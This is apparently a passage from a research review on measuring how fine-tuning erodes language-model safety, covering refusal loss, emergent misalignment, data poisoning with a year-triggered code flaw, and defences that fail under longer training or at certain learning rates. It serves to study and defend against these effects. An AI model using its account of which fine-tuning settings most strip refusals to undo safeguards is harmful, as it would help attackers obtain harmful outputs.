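Whether a safety loss looks targeted can depend on which capability test is used. Joshi and colleagues included two safety tests among their nine measures of what a model retains. The table shows five of the nine for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before and after ordinary fine-tuning on bar exam questions at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵.

| Test | Before | After |
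|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful requests (WildGuardTest) | 77.2% | 65.2% |
| General knowledge, multiple choice (MMLU) | 71.8% | 71.6% |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 72.3% | 52.9% |
| Coding | 60.1% | 45.4% |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 73.3% | 50.4% |

The 12-point fall in refusal looks like a targeted effect when plotted against MMLU, but like part of a general decline when plotted against any of the last three tests. MMLU is multiple choice, while the other tests require written answers. At the highest learning rate in the sweep, scores fell by about 20 to 49 points on tests with written answers, compared with 3 to 8 points on multiple-choice tests. Refusing a request also requires a written answer, so the capability test used for comparison should require one too.

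MMLU-Pro, as used in *TamperBench*, is probably a better choice than MMLU because the model has to write its answer. *TamperBench* compared it with other tests on 48 pairings of models and attacks. In the 28 cases where MMLU-Pro fell by at least 10%, scores for instruction following, conversation, mathematics and one coding test did too in 79% to 89% of cases, depending on the test. These figures don't show how often those abilities fall while MMLU-Pro holds steady. In such cases, a capability limit based on MMLU-Pro would let a damaged model through. Adding IFEval would help to catch them.

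Joshi and colleagues found that neither loss on the new task nor several measures of how far the weights moved clearly distinguished the runs that caused severe forgetting from those that did not, so training statistics are not a substitute for these tests. They also found that just three tests, MMLU, MATH and WildGuardTest, led to the same choice of settings as the full set of nine for all three of their tasks. In a study of refusal, WildGuardTest would belong on the safety axis, so another test with written answers, such as IFEval, would have to replace it among the capability tests.

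The most direct check to pair with a refusal test is a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as the 250 in XSTest. If a fine-tuned model answers these coherently and also answers the harmful ones, it has lost its refusals but not its ability to respond. The harmless requests also show whether a defence works by refusing too much, as the T-Vaccine model often did in TamperBench's general-knowledge tests.

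Honesty is harder to separate from capability because a false answer may come from ignorance. In the tool-use run at 5 × 10⁻⁵, accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell from 47.9% to 36.1%. MMLU fell by only about one point, which suggests a specific loss of truthfulness, but IFEval fell from 73.3% to 40.1%, so general damage is also plausible. Researchers can ask about the same facts in a neutral form that does not encourage deception, then measure dishonesty only on the questions that the fine-tuned model answers correctly in that form.

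In studies of emergent misalignment, a judge should score each answer for both alignment and coherence. The capability test should cover a different subject from the training data, because a model trained to give bad medical advice may choose wrong answers on a medical exam even if its medical knowledge is intact. Using that exam as the capability test would count part of the misalignment as capability loss and make the targeted effect look smaller than it is.

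## Thresholds, peaks and reversals in the response

Safety effects rarely change linearly with training strength. Harm can rise steadily, level off, stay near zero and then jump, or rise and then fall. A defence can hold up to some training strength and then fail. A study that tests only one or two training strengths can easily reach the wrong conclusion.

| Shape of the curve | Settings tested | Likely wrong conclusion |
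|---|---|---|
| Gradual rise | One, near the low end | The data are harmless |
| Plateau | Two, both on the flat part | The learning rate doesn't matter |
| Threshold | Two, both below the jump | The safeguard holds |
| Peak, then fall | Two, one on each side of the peak | Training length makes little difference |
| Late return | One, before the return | The defence prevents the effect |

### Plateaus and peaks with benign data

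*Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* found both a plateau and peaks. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmless examples selected as outliers, which takes 25 steps at the usual settings of five epochs and a batch size of 20. They tested the model on the harmful requests from the 2023 study by Qi and colleagues and used that study's 1-to-5 GPT-4 grading. The average score was 1.18 before fine-tuning, 1.21 after training on 100 random Dolly examples and 3.71 after training on the selected ones.

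Harmfulness increased with the learning rate, then levelled off above 5 × 10⁻⁵. One plausible reason is that this model and test have a ceiling, since training on openly harmful examples gave an average of only 3.55. A team that tried only 10⁻⁴ and 2 × 10⁻⁴ might conclude that the learning rate has no effect.

Harmfulness also peaked at about 50 to 100 selected examples and then declined. The researchers suggest that larger selections contain more material unrelated to harmfulness, which dilutes the effect. But the decline could also come from longer training, because the number of steps grows with the number of examples. At five epochs and a batch size of 20, 500 examples take 125 steps.

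The batch-size experiment gives some reason to doubt that dilution is the whole explanation. Harmfulness peaked at batch sizes between 10 and 20, even though every run used 100 selected examples. Over five epochs, those sizes give 25 to 50 steps, while a batch size of 2 gives 250. Too much training may therefore reduce harmfulness, although small batches also make each update noisier. Two more runs could help separate the explanations, one training on the top 100 examples for 125 steps and the other on the top 500 for 25 steps. A fall in harmfulness in the first run would suggest that longer training is responsible, and a fall in the second would suggest dilution.

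A curve can also slope down from the start if the model is already harmful. In another experiment, the researchers continued training a harmful model on 2,000 clinical questions and answers. Its harmfulness score after this second stage was 3.39 at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, 3.20 at 8 × 10⁻⁶ and 2.78 at 2 × 10⁻⁵. A model trained only on the clinical data scored 1.31.

The researchers conclude that the harm persists, which is true over this range. But the score was still falling at the highest rate, so the results don't show where it would level off. Higher rates might remove more of the original harm, but they might also cause new harm, as they did with Alpaca in the 2023 grid. The curve could then fall and rise again. Repeating the clinical-only control at every rate would separate the two effects.

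### How two curves make a peak

Harmfulness can peak and then fall even if the model never becomes more willing to refuse. To be useful for a harmful purpose, a model has to comply with the request and give a competent answer:

harmful output = chance of complying × average quality of the answers it gives

Training can make a model more likely to comply while lowering the quality of its answers. Suppose the chance of complying after T steps is 1 − e^(−T/100), and the quality of the answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, is e^(−T/900).

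| Steps | Chance of complying | Quality | Harmful output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 0.95 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| 230 | 90% | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| 500 | 99% | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The product peaks where compliance is growing by the same percentage per step as quality is shrinking. If *a* and *b* replace 100 and 900 in the two formulas, the peak comes at

T = *a* × ln(1 + *b*/*a*)

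With these values, the peak comes at 100 × ln 10, or about 230 steps. If quality decayed nine times as fast, with *b* = 100, the peak would come at 69 steps and reach only 0.25.

A team that tested 100 and 500 steps would get 0.57 both times and could easily conclude that training length makes no difference. Comparisons of defences can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a defence doubles *a* to 200, so compliance grows half as fast. The defence reduces harmful output from 0.57 to 0.35 at 100 steps, but at 1,000 steps harmful output is 0.33 with or without it. By then both models comply with nearly every request, and only the poor quality of their answers limits the harm.

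The shape of the response curve also depends on what the judge measures. A judge that records only whether the model complied would produce a plateau here, while one that also scores quality would produce a peak. Many judges fall between these two. In *Benign Samples Matter!*, a GPT-4 judge gave high harmfulness scores to models trained on very short answers, although their replies were often only a word or two long and so would have been of little practical help. The models' scores for general usefulness were noticeably lower.

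This model could explain why harmfulness declined with more epochs in the 2023 study by Qi and colleagues, who suspected overfitting. If it does, refusals should have stayed rare while the answers got worse.

### Misalignment that returns

*BLOCK-EM* shows how a defence can work in a short test and fail in a longer one. The researchers first identified 20 internal features of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that they could directly adjust to increase or reduce misalignment. They then fine-tuned the model on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice, with a penalty whenever one of these features moved in the misaligned direction. With a batch size of 64, one epoch takes about 92 steps.

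After one epoch without the penalty, 40% of answers to the test prompts were misaligned. A penalty strength of 1,000 reduced this to 21%, and a strength of 100,000 reduced it to 2.8%, although 12% of answers were then incoherent. With longer training, misalignment gradually came back even under strong penalties. At a strength of 3,000, it reached about 32% after two epochs.

The longer runs also used the constant schedule described earlier, which matches the total learning rate of the one-epoch runs only over the first epoch. By the end of the second epoch, the total has doubled and the rate has never fallen. This makes the 32% hard to compare with the one-epoch figures. The change of schedule can't explain why misalignment returned, though, because misalignment grew from epoch to epoch within runs that kept one schedule throughout. Adding a branch with learning-rate decay after each epoch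 would make the comparison fair. The second epoch also repeated the same examples, so a run on new ones would show whether misalignment returns without repetition.

The researchers then investigated how the misalignment had returned. The penalty stayed close to zero throughout training, so the blocked features had not simply become active again. The penalty acted at layer 20 of 32, so the later layers might have learned to work around it, but misalignment still returned when the researchers froze those layers. When they replaced the relapsed model's layer-20 activations with the original model's as it generated each token, misalignment fell to 0%. The harmful signal was therefore already present at layer 20, probably in features that the penalty didn't cover. Blocking a larger set of 100 features, including some found in the relapsed model, kept misalignment consistently lower.

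This suggests a general reason why misalignment can return late in training. The training data still reward bad advice after the defence blocks the easiest way to learn it, so the model can learn it another way with further training. The useful measure of such a defence is how much longer the protected model takes than the unprotected one to reach a given level of misalignment, which requires training both models until they reach it.

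### Reported phase transitions

Some studies describe the onset of emergent misalignment as a phase transition, like water freezing at a particular temperature. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible, and reported a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour. One of their measures detects turns in the path of the adapter's weights. At each step, it is the cosine of the angle between the direction from the current weights to those five steps earlier and the direction from the current weights to those five steps later. The cosine is −1 if training is moving in a straight line and 1 if it has completely reversed.

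*An Emergent Mirage* applied this measure to its cycles of fine-tuning on risky, then safe, then risky financial advice. It found a sudden turn at about step 200 of the first phase but none in the two later phases, even though behaviour changed rapidly at the start of the second. The size of the gradients did not clearly signal the transition either. The researchers conclude that these internal signs don't consistently accompany misalignment. However, the measure needs five steps on either side, so it could miss a change completed within the first few steps of a phase.

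Arnold and Lörch (2025) studied the change in behaviour as a whole. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Arnold and Lörch found that alignment accounted for only about 3% of the total shift and deteriorated last, after the changes in style and persona had peaked. An abrupt change in a model's internals or general behaviour may therefore happen at a different step from the loss of alignment. To claim that such a change marks the loss of alignment, a team needs to measure both at closely spaced checkpoints and show that they coincide across several seeds.

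### The safety basin

One explanation for thresholds is that a safety-trained model sits in a region of weight space where small changes do little harm. Peng and colleagues called this region the safety basin in *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024). They added random changes of increasing size to a model's weights and measured how often harmful requests succeeded. *AsFT* later gave a formal definition. If θ is the starting weights, *d*₁ and *d*₂ are random directions, and S is the rate at which harmful requests succeed, the basin contains the points where

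S(θ + α*d*₁ + β*d*₂) ≤ a chosen threshold

with limits on the sizes of α and β. The edge of the basin therefore depends partly on a threshold that researchers choose.

Peng and colleagues defined a score called VISAGE, the average safety margin over random changes of up to half the size of the weights. They found that larger changes left the models "completely broken". Suppose two models refuse every harmful request at first. Model A keeps refusing for changes of up to 10% in either direction and model B for changes of up to 30%, after which every harmful request succeeds. Averaged over changes of up to 50%, their margins are 20 and 60 out of 100. An ordinary safety test would not distinguish them. Peng and colleagues found a similar pattern in four real models, which had close success rates for harmful requests but different VISAGE scores.

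The basin also gives a testable prediction of when a safeguard should fail. If failure depends only on how far the weights have moved, the earlier estimate implies that a learning rate ten times lower should delay it by a factor of between 10, for consistent gradients, and 100, for noisy ones. If the safeguard fails at very different distances for different datasets, the direction of movement matters too.

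A safety basin that looks wide under random weight changes may be narrow in the direction that fine-tuning takes. If safety depends on 1,000 directions in a model with 8 billion weights, a random change puts only about one eight-millionth of its squared length into those directions. Fine-tuning can put much more of its change into them.

### A fourth-power growth law

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a theory of how training enters those sensitive directions. They define the loss of safety as the fall in the average log-probability that the model gives to ideal answers, such as refusals of harmful requests. Near the starting model, this loss grows with the square of the distance *d* moved in the sensitive directions:

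loss of safety ≈ ½λ*d*²

The curvature λ measures how quickly the loss grows with the distance *d* moved in a sensitive direction. The amount of training, *t*, is the learning rate times the number of steps. If the initial gradient already has a component *c* in that direction, then *d* = *ct* and the loss is ½λ*c*²*t*², so doubling the training quadruples the loss.

Springer and colleagues are mainly interested in harmless data whose initial gradient avoids the sensitive directions. The gradient changes as the model learns, so the path can bend towards them. If the bending has a constant acceleration γ, then *d* = ½γ*t*², and

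loss of safety ≈ ⅛λγ²*t*⁴

If doubling the training multiplies the loss by 16, a loss of 32 units after 100 steps would be only 2 units after 50 steps and 0.125 after 25. Someone testing at those three points could easily see a threshold, even though the curve is smooth.

The law depends on several conditions:

- The starting model already gives ideal answers with the right probabilities. Springer and colleagues say that weaker conditions would also do.
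- Safety depends on a small number of directions with high curvature.
- The initial gradient almost avoids those directions, and the path then bends towards them.
- Training follows the gradient in infinitely small steps, without the noise of batches or the rescaling in Adam.
- The model is still close to its starting point.

The result is also a lower bound, so the true loss could grow faster. If the initial gradient has a small component ε in the sensitive directions, the guaranteed distance is about ½γ*t*² − ε*t*. This is positive only once *t* exceeds 2ε/γ, so the bound gives no information about the very start of training unless ε is zero.

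The paper's main experiments support some of these conditions but don't test the fourth power. Springer and colleagues used 100 safe answers to measure curvature and found that it was concentrated in a few directions. They then fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and measured how much the weight changes overlapped with those directions. With full fine-tuning, overlap mostly distinguished the datasets that did serious damage from the harmless ones, except for one selection of Alpaca examples. With LoRA, there was no clear relationship. They did not measure the bending because it takes too much computation, so their claim that the damage is inevitable applies only where the bending occurs.

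The fourth-power law explains a quiet period followed by rapid failure better than it explains the sharp drops in refusals within five steps that Springer and colleagues also cite. It also assumes that the learning rate times the number of steps captures training strength, but in the model-organism experiments, that product was a poor measure under Adam and LoRA. A direct test would train with plain gradient descent at a constant learning rate and record the log-probability of refusals after 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps. On a log-log plot, the fourth-power law gives a line with a slope of 4, and the simpler case gives a slope of 2.

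### Real thresholds and artificial ones

A sudden jump may come from the way researchers measure or plot the effect. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues showed that some apparently sudden gains in model ability become smooth when researchers use a continuous score. *An Emergent Mirage* notes that alignment has no well-calibrated score of this kind. It reduces the judge's alignment scores to a pass/fail count, with a cut-off of 30 out of 100. *BLOCK-EM* similarly counts an answer as misaligned only if its severity is 4 or 5 out of 5.

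Suppose the average alignment score falls steadily by 10 points every 50 steps, and scores for individual answers vary around it with a standard deviation of 10.

| Steps | Average alignment score | Answers below 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 50 | 2% |
| 150 | 40 | 16% |
| 200 | 30 | 50% |
| 250 | 20 | 84% |

The percentage of bad answers rises sharply after step 100, although the average score changes at the same pace throughout. The team can detect this without a new training run by plotting the raw scores of the answers it already has. But if every answer scores either 90 or 10, an average of 50 doesn't describe any of them, and the percentage of bad answers is the better measure. Plotting the whole distribution at each checkpoint shows which case applies.

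Statistical significance can also create an artificial onset. Schreiber and Goldstein dated the onset of misalignment to the point when the difference from the secure-code control became significant. Suppose the true difference grows by 0.05 points per step. With a standard error of 0.3, it becomes significant at about step 12. Collecting four times as many responses halves the standard error and moves the onset to about step 6, although the model is the same.

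The same cut-off affects which models count as misaligned. With one seed, Llama-3.1-70B had a difference of 0.99 points, which was not significant, and Qwen3-235B had a difference of 1.02, which was. Three open models counted as misaligned with only one of the two seeds, but their differences were in the same direction with the other seed, so their apparent inconsistency may partly reflect the cut-off. The case for a real threshold is stronger for DeepSeek-V3.1. With one seed, its average difference stayed near zero until step 8 and then grew sharply. A pass/fail score can't explain that change because the measure was an average.

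The choice of horizontal axis can also create an apparent threshold. If misalignment is proportional to the learning rate, it might be 0.3% at 10⁻⁶, 3% at 10⁻⁵ and 30% at 10⁻⁴. These points look flat and then steep on the logarithmic axis that suits a sweep, but they form a straight line on a linear axis. Similarly, a curve that is steep when plotted against training steps may be gradual against training loss, which misalignment followed fairly closely in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*.

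On a sparse grid, any large difference in misalignment between neighbouring learning rates looks like a jump. Suppose misalignment rises from 2% at 10⁻⁵ to 34% at 10⁻⁴, and the team then tests three rates in between. If the rise is gradual, the difference between neighbours should shrink to about 8 percentage points. If there is a real threshold, one difference would still be close to 32 points.

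Averaging over seeds can hide a threshold. If ten runs each jump from 0% to 40% misaligned, the first at step 12, the next at step 14 and so on up to step 30, their average rises steadily by 4 points every two steps. Plotting a few runs separately, with closely spaced checkpoints, would reveal the jumps. Aligning the curves at each run's onset before averaging would preserve their shape.

Noise can also produce a peak. If the true response is flat across seven learning rates and each has one independent run, the highest result is equally likely to occur at any of them, so it falls between the two ends five times out of seven. Before reporting a peak, a team should rerun the highest point and its neighbours on both sides with new seeds, and use only the new results to judge whether that point is higher than its neighbours.

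## Comparing model sizes at a fixed learning rate

The simplest way to test whether large models are easier to corrupt than small ones is to fine-tune every size at the same learning rate, but this comparison can mislead. If the best learning rate falls with size, a rate that is much too low for a small model may be about right for a large one. The large model then learns more from the same data, so it can look more susceptible only because the learning rate suits it better.

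### Two identical curves

Suppose a small model learns an ordinary task best at a learning rate of 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ and a large one at 10⁻⁴. Suppose also that they otherwise respond identically to training on harmful data, so the large model's curve is the small model's curve moved half a decade to the left. The table gives invented rates of harmful answers.

| Learning rate | Small model | Large model |
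|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 1% | 5% |
| 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 5% | 20% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 20% | 45% |
| 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 45% | 60% |
| 10⁻³ | 60% | 25% |

The large and small models each give 45% harmful answers at their own best learning rate, and each peaks at 60%. But a team that trained both at 10⁻⁴ would report that the large model is more than twice as vulnerable, and at 10⁻³ it would report the opposite, because at that rate the large model has started to break down and the small one hasn't.

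Repeating the comparison at a second learning rate may not expose the problem. The large model looks worse at all four of the lower rates, so a team that tested any two of them would think its finding was robust.

For a small shift, the size of the false gap is roughly

false gap ≈ slope of the curve × difference in log(best rate)

The large model's curve rises at 50 points per decade between 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, so a half-decade shift produces a 25-point gap at 10⁻⁴. The same shift produces no gap on a plateau, where the slope is zero.

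### How the best rate changes with size

Thinking Machines publishes a formula for the best learning rate in its Tinker documentation. Thinking Machines' *Supervised Learning Hyperparameters* gives it as

best rate = 5 × 10⁻⁵ × M × (2000 / H)ᴾ

The first number is a base rate. M is 10 for LoRA and 1 for full fine-tuning. H is the model's hidden size, the number of values it uses internally to represent each token, which usually grows with the parameter count. The exponent P sets how fast the best rate falls as models get wider. It is 0.0775 for the Qwen family and 0.781 for the Llama family.

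The hidden sizes in this table are those of the Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters.

| Hidden size | LoRA rate with the Llama exponent | LoRA rate with the Qwen exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 4,096 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 8,192 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ |

Across this range, the best learning rate falls by a factor of three for Llama and by about 10% for Qwen. Comparing model sizes at a fixed rate would therefore be fair for Qwen but rather unfair for Llama.

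Thinking Machines says its predicted learning rates gave a loss within 0.5% of the best found in exhaustive sweeps. That is good enough for ordinary tuning, but the 0.5% refers to loss, and a rate can be fairly far from the best one while raising loss only slightly. The formula also covers only two model families. According to Thinking Machines' *tinker_cookbook.hyperparam_utils.get_lr*, the reference page for the function that computes the rate, any other model produces an error.

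For other models, Thinking Machines advises running a sweep. In the sample results in its *Tutorial 09*, the best learning rate was higher for the larger of two Nemotron models (10⁻³ with 120 billion parameters, 4 × 10⁻⁴ with 30 billion). This evidence is weak because the larger model's loss differed by only 0.0009 between those two rates, and the tutorial lists no run of the smaller model at 10⁻³.

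O'Neill and colleagues, whose schedule and epoch experiments appeared earlier, ran the largest public test of the question. They trained six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion. Each run trained for one epoch on 5,000 examples from one of four customer datasets. For LoRA, they tried five learning rates from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻³ at four batch sizes. For full fine-tuning, they tried four rates from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ at two batch sizes. They then fitted a formula of the same form as Tinker's to the validation losses.

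For LoRA, the best rate was 10⁻³ at every size in both families, and the fitted exponent was indistinguishable from zero. Using 10⁻³ everywhere raised the loss by less than 0.01 compared with tuning each case separately. For a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, 10⁻³ was also best in 13 of 16 combinations of dataset and batch size. The LoRA runs on two larger mixture-of-experts models, with 80 and 235 billion parameters, used only the default rate of 10⁻³, so they show that it works but not that it is best.

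Full fine-tuning worked best at a learning rate near 3 × 10⁻⁵, but how the best rate changes with model size is much less certain. For Qwen, the fitted exponent for the fall in the best rate with hidden size was 0.27, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.75. Hidden size grows fivefold from the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest, so the best rate could stay constant or fall by a factor of up to 3.3. For Llama, the interval is 0 to 0.97, so the best rate could stay constant or fall by up to half between 1 and 8 billion parameters.

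The two sources disagree about LoRA on Llama, though less than the exponents suggest. Tinker's exponent implies that the best learning rate falls by a factor of 1.7 between the 1- and 8-billion-parameter models. O'Neill and colleagues tried learning rates about a factor of three apart, so both models could easily do best at the same tested rate. Their fit interpolates between the tested rates, which helps detect smaller differences, but three Llama models over a twofold range of widths are too little data to show which source is right.

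They also disagree about how high the rate should be. O'Neill and colleagues' LoRA rate for Qwen is about twice Tinker's. The schedule may explain part of the difference. O'Neill and colleagues used cosine decay, while Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* used a constant rate, which adds up to twice as much over a run with the same peak rate. The ratio of the LoRA rate to the full fine-tuning rate is about 33 in one source and 10 in the other. An older version of Thinking Machines' LoRA guide put it at 20 to 100 "depending on model size". If the ratio did depend on model size, the best rate for at least one of the two methods would have to change with size.

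O'Neill and colleagues work at Baseten, which sells a training product. Baseten and Thinking Machines both benefit commercially if customers can get good results from a default learning rate. The customer datasets are anonymised, which makes the work hard to replicate. All the training answers had passed the customer's own evaluation, so they are cleaner than most fine-tuning data. These limitations don't make the flat optimum doubtful, but an independent sweep on public data would be more useful than another default.

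### Where the confound is worst

Models of different sizes can share a best learning rate but tolerate different ranges of rates. In O'Neill and colleagues' experiments, 38 LoRA runs ended with a higher validation loss than the untrained model, all of them at 3 × 10⁻³. These included all 16 Llama-3.1-8B runs at that rate. Other runs improved on the untrained model but deteriorated towards the end. These were also all at 3 × 10⁻³, and most involved the larger models. The paper attributes this to larger models having lower best rates, which is hard to reconcile with its own main finding. A simpler reading is that larger models break down at lower rates, even where the best rate does not change with size.

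A safety comparison at 3 × 10⁻³ would therefore set broken large models against working small ones.

The confound is probably mild for LoRA on Qwen3 models at moderate learning rates. It could be serious for Llama models spanning a wide range of sizes, near the top of any learning-rate range, and for full fine-tuning, where the best rate might move by a factor of three. It also matters more where the safety curve is steep.

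All of these results concern task loss, and nobody has shown that safety curves shift along the learning-rate axis with model size in the same way. A large model could have the same best learning rate for the task as a small one but lose its refusals at a tenth of that rate. That would be a real difference in susceptibility, and a comparison at one fixed rate could miss it.

### A published claim about size

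In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested whether larger models learn more from a small share of bad examples in otherwise harmless data. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used three datasets of 5,000 examples each, in which up to 2% of the examples were bad. The bad examples were harmful answers in one dataset, politically biased answers in another, and in the third, code with a security flaw that appears only when the prompt gives a certain year. After each epoch, they scored the model's behaviour and subtracted its score from before training.

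Every open model was fine-tuned with the same settings, using QLoRA, which is LoRA on a model whose frozen weights are compressed, here to 4 bits. The learning rate started at 5 × 10⁻⁵ and fell linearly to zero over five epochs, or 6,250 steps at a batch size of 4. There was no sweep over learning rates.

To estimate the effect of size, Bowen and colleagues fitted

increase in score = series effect + poisoning-rate effect + β × log(parameters)

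A positive β means that larger models within a series learn more of the bad behaviour. After five epochs, β was statistically significant for harmful answers (0.063) and political bias (0.040), but not for the code flaw (0.024, p = 0.13). If the logarithm is natural, a model ten times larger gained about 0.15 more on the harmfulness scale, which runs from 0 to 1.

Under Tinker's formula, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ is about a sixth of the best LoRA rate for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and nearly a third of the best rate for one with 70 billion. The larger model would be training closer to its best rate, which could make it look more susceptible even if it were not. The formula predicts almost no such difference between sizes for Qwen. If this confound contributes to the size trend, the trend should be steeper within Llama series than within Qwen series.

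The best learning rate may also depend on the batch size. Thinking Machines' guide describes a regime in which the best rate grows with the square root of the batch size. If that held down to a batch of 4, the best rate there would be nearly six times lower than at 128, and 5 × 10⁻⁵ might have been too high for the largest Llama models. But O'Neill and colleagues found almost no dependence on batch size between 8 and 64. So we can't tell from the published settings which way any bias ran.

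Agreement across epochs is weaker evidence than it seems against the explanation that large models merely learn faster. For harmful answers, β was 0.037 after one epoch and then stayed between 0.056 and 0.063. If large models merely learned faster, small ones should eventually have caught up, and they showed no sign of doing so. But under linear decay, 84% of the total learning rate has been applied by the end of the third epoch, so the small models may have failed to catch up because training had nearly stopped.

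The trend reversed in Gemma 2, where larger versions learned less of the harmful and biased behaviour. The researchers chose this series for attention after seeing the results, so they applied a statistical correction for that choice, and the reversal still held. They suggest that Gemma 2's training by distillation (learning from a larger model's outputs) may be responsible, or that its smallest version is unusually fragile. Another possible explanation is that the best learning rate changes with size differently in Gemma 2 than in the other series. A learning-rate sweep of Gemma 2 alone would test this with fairly little compute.

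Bowen and colleagues used only LoRA, and their result may not carry over to full fine-tuning. They think substantially different results are unlikely, partly because they expect LoRA to train roughly the same proportion of parameters in each model. But at a fixed rank, that proportion varies with model size. In the experiments by O'Neill and colleagues, rank 64 trained 12.6% of the parameters in Qwen3-0.6B and 3.1% in Qwen3-32B. How the best learning rate varies with model size is also less certain for full fine-tuning.

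The study found that, under one plausible QLoRA recipe, larger models in most series picked up more of the bad behaviour. This matters in practice if people copy recipes without adjusting them for size. The study doesn't establish that larger models would still be more susceptible if the recipe were tuned separately for each model, or that safety training in particular is weaker in them. The researchers note that larger models may simply learn more from each example, and propose checking whether the size trend is stronger for harmful behaviour than for benign behaviour. A small model can also score as less harmful because it answers less well.

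### Fairer comparisons

Four designs avoid giving every size one rate, and they answer different questions.

| Design | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Sweep the learning rate for every size | Do the curves differ in height and shape, or only in position? |
| Match the models by training loss | Which model changes more for the same progress on the training data? |
| Use each model's best task setting | What would developers who tune each model end up with? |
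| Compare the worst results within one capability limit | How much harm could an attacker get from each model? |

Of these methods, only a full sweep reveals a pure shift. In the invented example, the two curves would coincide if each were plotted against the learning rate divided by that model's best task rate. The number of runs grows with the number of sizes, so three sizes at seven rates take 21 runs before any repeats. A team that can't do that many could run each size at a third of the expected best rate, at that rate, and at three times that rate. If the ranking of the models changes across these rates, the team should not publish a ranking.

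Matching models by training loss needs care because larger models usually start with a lower loss. If a small model starts at 1.2 and a large one at 0.9, and both are trained to 0.8, the small model's loss falls by 0.4 and the large one's by only 0.1, so the small model has changed far more. Matching the drop in loss from each model's starting point is usually better. Even this is doubtful across model families, because different tokenisers split the same text into different tokens. Models trained to the same loss can also differ in how much general ability they lose, as explained in an earlier section.

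For claims about ordinary developers, it is natural to compare models at the settings where each does best on the task, but here too several settings may do about equally well. In the invented table, raising or lowering the learning rate from its best value by a factor of about three changes the share of harmful answers from 45% to 20% or 60%, depending on the direction. The comparison should therefore cover all of each model's near-best rates, such as those within 0.01 of the lowest loss, the margin O'Neill and colleagues use.

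For deliberate misuse, the right comparison is each model's worst result within a capability limit, and the models don't need to have been trained equally. *TamperBench* used this design. The search has to reach the learning rate at which each model breaks down, which may be lower for larger models. A grid with the same maximum learning rate for every model can waste many of a large model's trials on broken runs and still stop before a small model's worst case.

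These designs can produce different results without any of them being wrong. A large model might be safer than a small one when each is fine-tuned at its best learning rate for the task, but still yield more harm to an attacker who searches the whole range of learning rates.

### The same problem with pretraining length

Models also differ in pretraining length. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on an instruction-following test than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. The researchers tuned the learning rate for each checkpoint, so a shared rate can't explain this result.

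However, the checkpoints came from a single pretraining run, so each was saved at a different point in that run's learning-rate decay. To remove this difference, the researchers pretrained much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens each, and let the learning rate fall to zero every time. They then fine-tuned the models in two ways.

At any fixed learning rate, the damage to general language modelling grew steadily with pretraining length. The researchers fixed the rate to change every model by a consistent amount, but they don't formally justify assuming that it does. When they instead tuned the rate for each model's performance on the new task, the results were more mixed. In the main experiments, with models of 30 million parameters, longer pretraining still eventually made general ability worse for four of the six fine-tuning datasets and task performance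 worse for two. For a dataset of questions about social situations, neither got worse.

Springer and colleagues attribute the difference to how the best learning rate changes as pretraining gets longer. If it stays constant, both task performance and general ability eventually decline. If it falls slowly, task performance can keep improving while general ability declines. If it falls fast enough, smaller updates make up for the greater sensitivity and neither declines. Testing only one fixed rate would have revealed the sensitivity, but not which of these outcomes a developer should expect.

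This also affects comparisons of size, because developers often train every model in a series on a similar number of tokens. On 15 trillion tokens, a model with 8 billion parameters sees nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, while one with 70 billion sees about 210. If sensitivity depends on that ratio, the smaller model will be more fragile for reasons that have little to do with size itself. The researchers saw no decline in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, and the decline in OLMo-1B began at roughly 2,500. Tokens per parameter is a guess at the right scale, and the experiments measured general ability and task performance, not refusal. Separating size from pretraining length would require models of several sizes, each pretrained for several lengths, with a separate learning-rate sweep for every combination.

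## Summarising and comparing curves

A sweep gives a curve for each method, but readers usually want one number per method to compare. Any such number leaves out part of the curve, and two reasonable summaries can favour different methods on the same data. Before seeing the results, a team should therefore choose a summary that fits its claim.

### Five summaries

As before, *e*(η, T) is the change in the measured behaviour after T steps at learning rate η.

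| Summary | Definition | Claim it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate at half effect (η₅₀) | Rate at which a fitted curve reaches half its plateau | One method needs stronger training than another to produce the effect |
| Steps to a threshold | Smallest T with *e*(η, T) ≥ *c* | A safeguard lasts for a stated amount of training |
| Average over log learning rate | Area under the curve ÷ width of the range | Fine-tuning typically has a large or small effect |
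| Maximum under a capability limit | Highest *e* among settings within the limit | An attacker can get at most this much harm |
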